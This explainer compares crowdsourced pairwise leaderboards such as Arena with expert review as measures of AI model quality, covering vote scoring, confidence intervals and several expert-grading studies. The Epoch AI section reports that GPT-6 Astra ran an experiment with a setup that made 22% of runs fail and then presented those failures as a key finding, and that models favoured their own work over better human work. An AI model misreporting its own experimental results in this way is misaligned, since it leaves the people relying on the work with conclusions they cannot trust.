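# Crowdsourced pairwise leaderboards and expert review as measures of AI quality

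## How votes and expert judgements become a ranking of AI models

Crowdsourced leaderboards and expert review both measure the quality of AI models by asking people to judge their answers. Most of these models are large language models, programs that answer a written request with text, computer code or other work. A computer can mark some of that work, such as answers to a multiple-choice exam, but there is no answer key for a cover letter or an explanation of a blood test, so people have to read and judge those. Any member of the public can judge answers for a crowdsourced leaderboard, while expert review uses people whose skill in the subject has been checked.

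The largest public leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same request and pick the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. By March 2024 the site had drawn more than a million visits, according to the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024). That September it moved to its own site, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step toward independence. The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025 (Zhang, *LMArena*, 2026). In January 2026 the company, by then called LMArena, shortened its name to Arena and reported 5 million monthly users. Five months later its chief executive reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). The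 company now sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. It runs separate boards for images, video, web development and other work. Its board for everyday chat, Text Arena, listed 427 models on 22 November 2026 and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### One battle, from prompt to unmasking

Suppose a visitor to Arena opens battle mode and asks for help with a letter of complaint to an airline. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation first. The voting options are Model A, Model B, a tie, and "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next request, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't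 count towards the official ranking, which uses only blind votes, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Many battles end without a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million blind battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called 18.7% of them a tie and rejected both answers in another 17.0%, so they picked a winner in just under two thirds.

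Voters are unpaid and can leave without voting if they are unsure. Arena considers this a strength because the votes come from people interested in the answer. It also says the community includes many subject-matter experts. That may well be true, but the site does not check qualifications, so a cardiologist's vote on a question about heart rhythm counts the same as anyone else's.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and Arena can select new or leading models more often than others. Unreleased models also take part under code names. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the leaderboard.

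Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that thin out repeated prompts (about 10% of votes), drop conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and exclude users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from battles that begin as ordinary one-model chats. Arena converts one in ten of these chats partway through, and the resulting battles contain longer and harder requests.

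### From votes to scores

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that gives each competitor a single positive number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two out of three battles. To find the strengths, a computer searches for the set of numbers that makes the votes cast across all battles most probable.

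Raw strengths are awkward to read, so Arena puts them on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. The Arena score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant, which means that a tenfold advantage in strength becomes a gap of 400 points. Writing d for A's score minus B's, the formula turns into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 400-point gap, the stronger model should win 91% of battles, or ten for every one it loses. Gaps near the top of the board are far smaller. A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%, a 30-point lead about 54%, and a 2-point lead 50.3%. It would take a very large number of battles to distinguish a 2-point lead from a coin toss.

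Adding the same constant to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1500 does not stand for any particular level of ability, and scores from different boards are not comparable. The formula can, however, be used to compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, the two gaps add up to 200 points, and A should beat C in 76%. This inference assumes that one number per model is enough to describe which models beat which.

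Ties need a separate rule because the basic formula allows only wins and losses. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, a user quoted older Chatbot Arena code that gave each model half a win for either a tie or a vote of "both are bad". Under that rule, two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores, so the ranking doesn't show whether voters found either answer acceptable. The percentages above are then best read as shares of points, with half a point for a draw.

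Chatbot Arena first used the Elo method, which adjusts two ratings after each game, and moved in December 2023 to Bradley-Terry, which fits the ratings to all the games at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that Elo ratings can follow a competitor whose strength changes but never settle, while a Bradley-Terry fit settles on the true strengths, provided these exist and are fixed. The change was sensible because a given version of a language model should stay the same, whereas chess players improve and decline.

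Rankings are less reliable when some models have been compared more often than others. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, July 2025) reports a comparison of several rating systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could be rated too highly. The researchers preferred Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming. In the same month, Arena began to give battles less weight the more often they appear in the data. This corrects for uneven sampling but widens the margins of error, and it cannot make up for a new model's lack of votes.

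Arena also adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model to adjust for the length and formatting of answers (style control) and for two biases it found in the converted chats. Voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

### Reading a top ten

The table below shows the top-ranked models on Text Arena for 23 to 29 November 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The word in brackets after each model's name is its effort setting. The last two columns are calculated from the scores and margins.

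| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Expected wins for the top model against it | Best rank its margin allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% | 1 |
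| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% | 3 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% | 4 |

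The top ten models are within 26 points of each other, so visitors comparing the first with the tenth would prefer the first a little more than half the time.

The figure after each ± gives a 95% confidence interval. If Arena repeated the voting many times with new votes from the same public, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes from that public would produce. More votes narrow the interval, but slowly. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points, and by a standard approximation the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. For Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes, that gives 10 points, which matches the published figure. By the same approximation, separating two models that are 2 points apart would take about 230,000 votes for each, and no model in the table has half that many.

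Arena therefore publishes two kinds of rank, defined in its *Ranking Method*. The raw rank is a model's position when models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends exceed its lower end. Two models tie if their spreads overlap. In the table, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Muse Wonder's from 1506 to 1518. These overlap by a point, so Muse Wonder could be first, as could any of the top four.

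This rule is cautious. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which here is about 12 points. The two models are 15 points apart, so a direct test of that pair alone would separate them. Caution still makes sense on a page where readers compare dozens of pairs at once, because some gaps will look convincing by luck.

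A model's rank can change a lot while its score barely changes. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ±4. By late November they had lost only 3 and 2 points but had fallen to sixth and seventh, mainly because stronger models had joined the leaderboard. Smaller changes in rank may mean nothing. In the table IT之家 published on 23 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth. A week later they had swapped places after Fable 5.2 lost one point, which was well within its margin of 8.

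### The main forms of expert review

Expert review methods fall into a few types, which differ in the question the expert answers. Expert review has no central site or single formula.

In rubric grading, specialists list in advance what a good answer must contain and assign points to each item. For a question about sudden chest pain, a panel of doctors might award ten points for advice to call an ambulance and five for asking about other symptoms, and deduct eight for a dangerous suggestion about medication. A grader then checks each answer against the list, and the model's score is the share of available points it earns, averaged over many questions. Readers can see from the rubric why an answer received its mark, and a second grader can repeat the work. However, an answer earns nothing for merits the panel did not foresee.

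Blind comparison by professionals is closer to an Arena battle. For example, a practising accountant receives two sets of accounts prepared from the same records, without knowing who or what made them, and chooses the better one. If one set is the work of a human colleague, the result is the share of comparisons in which the model equals or beats a person. The Bradley-Terry formula would work as well here as it does for crowd votes. Expert comparisons differ from Arena battles in who judges, how long they look, and whether the tasks come from the judges' own curiosity or from an organiser's list.

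In the third approach, experts judge whether the work is good enough to use. For example, an editor decides whether to run an article, or a client decides whether to pay for a logo. The result is an acceptance rate, which, unlike a ranking, can show that even the best of forty models produces work no employer would take. But an acceptance rate barely distinguishes between models that all fail or all pass.

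Expert judgements are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and they are subject to sampling error too. If reviewers judge 200 pieces of work and accept half, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate extends about 7 percentage points either way. The same margin on a win rate near 50% equals nearly 50 Elo points, about twice the spread of the top ten above.

Since November 2025, Arena has run a leaderboard called Arena Expert, which uses only what Arena describes as the hardest and most specific 5.5% of prompts. The people who wrote those prompts cast the votes, and Arena does not verify their expertise, so the results are crowd votes on difficult questions rather than expert judgements.

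### Reliability, validity and three meanings of quality

The reliability of a measurement is how far it gives the same result when repeated with new votes, with other judges, or at a later date. Its validity is how far it tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. A confidence interval on an Arena score concerns only reliability. Claude Opus 4.6's margin of 3 points means that another 84,109 votes from the same public would very probably give nearly the same score. If that public tends to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the new votes will reflect the same preference.

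Reliability also depends on the form of the question. Chen and colleagues used Arena's records to track votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among voters who chose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The same voters grew harsher over time, which suggests that their standards rose. The data contain no prompt text, so requests may have gradually become harder, although the trend remained after controlling for language, topic and difficulty.

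So the judgement "A is better than B" kept its meaning from month to month, while the standard behind "this is not good enough" shifted. This favours comparison for both crowds and experts. Chen and colleagues studied the public rather than professionals, but reviewers in an acceptance test make the same kind of absolute judgement, so comparing acceptance rates from 2024 and 2026 could mislead if the reviewers' standard changed in between.

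Validity is a harder problem, because "quality" can mean at least three things: whether the user likes a reply, whether it is correct, and whether it completes the task. Suppose a landlord asks for help ending a tenancy. One model writes a friendly, well-organised reply that gets the notice period wrong. Another states the law accurately and at length but doesn't draft the letter. A third writes a curt letter with the right date, ready to sign. The landlord, who doesn't know the law, may well like the first reply best. A lawyer marking for correctness would fail that reply and pass the other two, although only the third completes the task.

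A crowd vote most directly measures what users like. IT之家 tells readers of its weekly tables that the ranking reflects subjective preference and is not an absolute test of ability. Rubrics focus more on correctness, and acceptance tests on whether the work does the job. These measures overlap, since a voter who knows the subject will penalize an error and an expert can be swayed by good prose. But because their emphasis differs, a crowd and a panel can rank the same models differently without either having made a mistake.

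Arena has also begun to rank models by how users behave. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, covers longer tasks and uses signals such as whether the user downloads the finished file, objects, or has to try again. These signals reflect usefulness more closely than votes do, but a user might still download a letter without noticing that its date is wrong.

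## The case for ranking models by crowd votes

In the spring of 2023, new chat models were appearing every week, and researchers at LMSYS wanted to compare them. In the *Chatbot Arena* launch post that May, they gave a practical reason for asking the public to vote: it is very hard to write a program to grade open-ended answers. The first leaderboard ranked nine models using 4,700 votes collected in about a week.

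The founders and their supporters have since expanded that practical reason into a broader argument for crowd votes. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a long critique of Arena's practices, calls the site a critical platform for live evaluation. But some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

### Open-ended questions and fresh prompts

The 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper objected to the usual way of testing models, which was to ask them fixed questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they miss the back-and-forth of ordinary use and don't suit tasks without an answer key. This is a good reason to use human judges, but it doesn't show that the judges should be visitors to a website, since a panel of professionals could also assess open-ended work such as a cover letter.

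That also assumes that users know what they want from an answer. On Arena, the voter also wrote the prompt. A woman who asks for a toast for her sister's wedding knows the sister, the family and which jokes they would dislike, and a review panel doesn't. The assumption is weakest when people ask because they don't know the subject, as with the landlord who couldn't tell that the notice period was wrong.

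A Basque experiment supports Arena's view that using unpaid voters helps. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran a two-week arena for Basque speakers, with prizes for the most active. About 1,680 people took part and cast 12,890 votes, but the prizes also attracted people who voted in bulk to win, whom the organisers had to find and ban.

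Voters also have an easy task, which is to pick the better of two responses. The *Chatbot Arena* paper chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get a large number of strangers to use the same grading scale. Chen and colleagues found drift in "both are bad" votes but not in choices between two models, which supports that decision.

Fresh prompts also make it harder for a model to score well from memory. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, but Arena's visitors make up new questions all the time. LMArena reported that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh. Nobody can memorise the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet, but developers can learn what kinds of questions visitors ask and what kinds of answers they pick. LMArena also shares some of its data with developers to help them improve their models in the community's view.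 Its conclusion that no model could "predict and plan for" its evaluation therefore goes too far.

### Blind votes, many voters and an open door

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting out of brand loyalty, so an unknown company's model competes on the same terms as Google's. Blind voting also protected the organisers' credibility, because the model at the top of their first leaderboard, Vicuna, was their own. Blind voting works less well with regular visitors who have learned to recognise a model's style.

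More votes make a leaderboard more reliable, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out when they are as likely to help one model as another. Arena tells visitors that more votes also make its leaderboard more "representative", but they don't if they come from the same enthusiasts.

Arena also says that good evaluation should reflect real-world diversity and lived experience, "not just expert opinion". Any panel has its own tastes, and somebody has to pick its members, whereas nobody picks the voters on an open site. This argument is strongest for people whom test-makers neglect. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) points out that French made up only 0.16% of the training text of Llama 2, a widely used model from Meta. The paper describes the French government's response, a public arena called Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Like Arena, it shows visitors two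 anonymous answers, and it doesn't ask them to create an account. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and more than 250,000 votes.

But when anyone can vote, the ranking reflects the preferences of those who choose to take part rather than a panel's, and these voters aren't a cross-section of the public. The *Chatbot Arena* paper expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of its conversations were in English. Most participants in the Basque arena had a university degree. Many schools and universities use Compar:IA, which may explain why science, technology and education account for 32% of its topics.

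### The 2024 check against experts

The *Chatbot Arena* paper tested some of these premises on its own data, which at the time consisted of about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. To see how varied the prompts were, the researchers converted each one into numbers representing its meaning, grouped prompts with similar numbers, and had GPT-4-Turbo name each group from ten examples. This produced 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

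They then checked whether the prompts could be used to distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and compared answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of voters. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Some prompts were therefore hard enough to separate the two models. But the size of a model's lead depends on what visitors ask, and a leaderboard based only on film recommendations would have scored these two models almost equally.

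The most important test compared the crowd's votes with expert judgments. The researchers picked 160 battles at random between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, spending three to five minutes on each battle and checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

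Those percentages look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Suppose one judge picks it in a share p of battles and another in a share q, and neither pays any attention to the answers. They will still agree in a share

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The crowd chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time, so the formula gives about 75%. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for every pair of judges.

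| GPT-4-Turbo against | Judges compared | Agreement found | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

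The crowd and the expert agreed slightly less often than chance would predict in one row, and 4 to 12 points more often in the others. Each pairing had at most 160 battles, so every figure is uncertain by roughly five points or more. The calculation also ignores ties. Counting them would lower the chance figures and make the votes look better. Even so, this is weak evidence that a single vote matches an expert's judgement of the same two answers.

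It is better evidence about totals. The crowd and the experts both made GPT-4-Turbo the clear winner of both pairings, though by a smaller margin in the crowd's votes. Its win rate in one pairing was 81% with the crowd and 87% and 89% with the experts, and in the other it was 76% with the crowd and 83% and 89% with the experts. Random carelessness would have this effect. If 9 votes in 100 went to the wrong side by accident, a true win rate of 88% would show up as 81%. Such errors shrink the margin but leave the order unchanged, so the ranking would still be correct. However, the paper attributes most of the crowd's shortfall to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and overlooked errors may not be random, because they help whichever model makes mistakes that are hard to spot.

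The experts were Berkeley graduate students who weren't assigned prompts by field. The test therefore compared a quick reading with a careful one, and it doesn't show how a doctor or a lawyer would have judged the answers. Most disagreements between the two students arose because the prompt had no right answer, which fits the founders' view of open-ended work.

GPT-4, acting as a judge, also reached a similar level of agreement with the students, matching them in 76% to 81% of cases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an earlier paper, had found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

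The validation also used pairs of models that were easy to tell apart. GPT-4-Turbo was more than 200 Elo points ahead of both opponents in the crowd's votes, while the whole top ten of Text Arena in late November 2026 fits within 26 points. The 2024 result doesn't show whether specialists would rank those ten models in the same order as the crowd.

### When preference is the target

The boldest version of the case is that, for everyday assistance, a model's quality is just how much people prefer its answers. The founders came close to saying so when they presented *Chatbot Arena* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 and, in their slides, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". On this view, if most people who ask for a holiday plan prefer one model's plans, then those plans are better. An expert has nothing further to discover, and a travel agent who disagrees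 is only expressing another preference.

If that is right, agreement with experts is irrelevant, so the 2024 validation can't support the claim. Defenders of the claim would need to show that the voters resemble the people who will use the models, and that both groups ask for similar things. The *Chatbot Arena* paper raised doubts about both points, warning that prompts typed into a chat site might not match professional or specialised use.

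The case for crowd votes also requires evidence that the choice a user makes in a minute or two matches the one they would make later. Even if satisfaction is the right target, a vote is only an early estimate of it. For example, someone may vote for a holiday plan and regret the vote when they arrive and find that the museum it recommends is closed on Mondays.

One way around this is to watch what people choose when they have something at stake. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to rank models by their use on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between them. These companies have good reason to choose well because they need the models for real work. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet topped OpenRouter's table for the month but ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena.

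Both tables record preferences, so the mismatch doesn't prove either wrong. OpenRouter's customers care about price, and Willison notes that one large customer could distort the ranking by switching models. Still, the mismatch makes "what people prefer" a less definite target than it sounds, because preferences depend on who is choosing and what they stand to lose.

### When preference is a proxy

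The more modest version is that votes are a proxy for quality and put models in roughly the right order of accuracy or skill. Arena's founders have argued this too. Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) discussed how user preferences reveal models' capabilities, and where they fail to, in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast from the investment firm a16z, which had sponsored the original project. Unlike a preference, a proxy can be wrong, so this claim needs checking against expert judgement or tests with known answers.

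Compar:IA's leaderboard, like Arena's, uses the Bradley-Terry model, but Termignon and colleagues say it reflects relative preferences rather than performance on particular tasks and is "not a formal benchmark".

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is mainly about presentation, but it also compares Compar:IA's vote-based ranking with tests that don't use votes. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, across 38 models, and 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, across 32. By a standard conversion, a correlation of 0.72 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about three in four pairs of models, compared with half by chance. The correlation was only about 0.4 with LiveBench and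 two coding tests, though each of those comparisons covered 17 models or fewer.

Votes therefore carry information about capability. They are more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing between models of similar strength, and they can be badly wrong in particular cases. In July 2026, Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking placed Gemini 2.5 Flash fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth, while the Epoch index scored Flash 140 and Pro 155. The leaderboard puts these two in the wrong order for capability, though it is still an accurate record of what French visitors liked. They may have asked for things that both models do well, and preferred how Flash did them.

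Votes and test scores agreed more closely in the Basque arena, where the models differed much more. Sainz and colleagues gave their models standard tests and also had people vote on their answers. Training on Basque text raised test accuracy by up to 12 percentage points and the arena score by more than 300 points. Voters also judged content and language separately, which helped the researchers see whether a model was winning because of its content or its fluent Basque.

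Arenas have since spread to tasks where it is harder to argue that quality is whatever voters prefer. *DSArena* (2026) lists one for code completion and one for questions about scientific literature, and introduces its own for data science, in which models analyse data and write a full report. A reader may well prefer the more polished of two reports even if its calculations are wrong. DSArena also collects voters' reasons and data on how each analysis ran, so researchers can compare what people chose with what the model did.

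## The case for expert review

Supporters of expert review think that voters often miss serious mistakes, and that this matters more as models improve. Their argument has four parts:

1. Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject or take the time to check.
2. Most people who vote on public leaderboards do neither.
3. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors is of this kind.
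4. Votes are therefore least informative about the work in which mistakes cost the most.

### Errors that a reader can't see

A fully accurate answer can still mislead. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle messy tax records, includes a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that both dates qualify, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if the sale were long delayed. A tax adviser would know to look for that warning, but Anna had no reason to.

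Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had a similar problem when it gave models some of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set such a low limit on how much text they could use that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most readers of the write-up would see an interesting result, but someone who had run such experiments would suspect the setup.

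Surge and Epoch picked these examples to make a point, so they prove that hidden errors occur but not how often.

### Surge AI's check of 500 votes

Surge AI criticizes the voters most harshly, in an essay titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. It claims that visitors skim two answers for two seconds and click on the one that looks better, so long answers with bold headings and emojis beat correct ones. Surge also says that nobody removes voters who repeatedly miss made-up facts, and concludes that no statistical correction can fix the results.

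Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example it describes, the voter chose an answer that places Dorothy's line in *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City over one that correctly places it at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer equated the size of a 9-inch round cake pan with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Each voter could have caught the error without an expert by spending a few minutes checking the film or calculating the areas.

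The 52% is hard to take at face value. If the voters and Surge's reviewers each had to pick one of two answers, random votes would have produced 50% disagreement, so the votes would contain no information. That can't be true of the site as a whole. In the 2024 check against Berkeley graduate students, the crowd disagreed with them in only 17% to 27% of battles, although those battles were between unequal models. Surge may have picked close battles, or counted a disagreement whenever its reviewers would have called a tie. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. It also treats disagreement as error by labeling the figure "52% Wrong", but even the two graduate students sometimes disagreed with each other.

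Surge has a commercial interest too. It sells expert annotation, which is paid labelling and grading of material for AI developers, so it gains if developers stop trusting volunteers. Its two examples are still good, but the 52% figure shouldn't carry much weight.

The 2024 check is better evidence that voters miss errors, because the students looked up facts and many voters evidently hadn't. But some voters do check answers. A programmer can run the code before voting, and people who plan to act on an answer have more reason to verify it than a stranger does.

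Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers. They base this on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. That is evidence that developers can adapt to voters' tastes, but it doesn't show that voters overlook errors.

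### What is left when the obvious mistakes are gone

Suppose a model makes 20 obvious mistakes and 5 hidden ones per 100 answers, and its successor makes 1 obvious mistake and 3 hidden ones. The successor makes fewer of both, but the hidden share has risen from a fifth of all mistakes to three quarters. Voters would easily notice this improvement, but most wouldn't notice if a third model eliminated the 3 hidden mistakes.

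Some recent reports fit this pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work through projects containing thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Weaker models failed at basic execution, while stronger models made different types of errors. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the gaps in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts), which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement.

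But many of the remaining faults are easy to see. When Epoch asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in its house style, the model included so much information that the chart communicated poorly. Nobody needs training to prefer the simple chart that Epoch's designer made for the same task. An Arena voter, however, would have compared the model's chart only with another model's attempt, which might have been just as cluttered. So some of the value of expert review comes from comparison with good human work rather than from the judges' knowledge.

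The claim about high stakes also needs narrowing, because hidden errors aren't always costly. Nobody loses money if an answer is wrong about when Dorothy says her line. Anna's missing deadline is serious because she might learn of it only after the sale, long after her chance to vote on the answer. The argument is strongest for advice like this, where the harm is large and appears late, and much weaker for a program that crashes as soon as someone runs it.

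### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch's tests come closer than Surge's audit to showing what expert review can find. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

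Epoch then scored the work using a rubric based on what it requires of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the task, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected or revised it.

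The next round, in November, covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on those two and four others. Epoch again graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a reason not to use them as graders.

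A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because a task passes only if the model meets all its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With twenty requirements, that falls to 2%. In practice failures tend to cluster, so the true pass rates would be somewhat higher. The same effect appears in AA-Briefcase, where Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

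Eleven tasks with one attempt each make a small test. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as Fable's lead. The finding that no model passed any task doesn't depend on that gap, but it does depend on which tasks Epoch includes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make models look less useful than they are.

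### The same models by three measures

The table compares Epoch's hand grading with its benchmark-based Capabilities Index and votes on Text Arena. The index scores for the October models come from Mantell and Stewart, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Arena figures are for 23 to 29 November.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
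|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 169 | 174 | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch's employee standard | 65% | 65% | 82% | 65% |
| Text Arena | 1502 ±5 (ninth) | outside top ten | 1502 ±8 (eighth) | outside top ten |

Epoch's graders saw a large difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the benchmark index showed almost none. Both Astra models matched or beat their rivals on the index at some point, but if Epoch's two rounds were equally hard, OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one at Epoch's work.

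The voters gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same score, although the newer model did much better on both of Epoch's measures. But the voters may agree with the graders on the choice between the two companies, because both Fable models made Arena's top ten and neither Astra model did. GPT-6.2 Astra's absence is weak evidence, since it came out only in mid-November and may not have had enough votes for a place.

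Other specialists might not agree with Epoch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners, although the model did badly at software engineering. The tasks cover fields such as chip design, finance and law, which have little in common with Epoch's graphics and research reports. An employer in one of these fields would learn more from this test than from Epoch's.

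### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, worked with Scale Labs to build a larger test, the Remote Labor Index, from freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. For each project, the organisers have the work that a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

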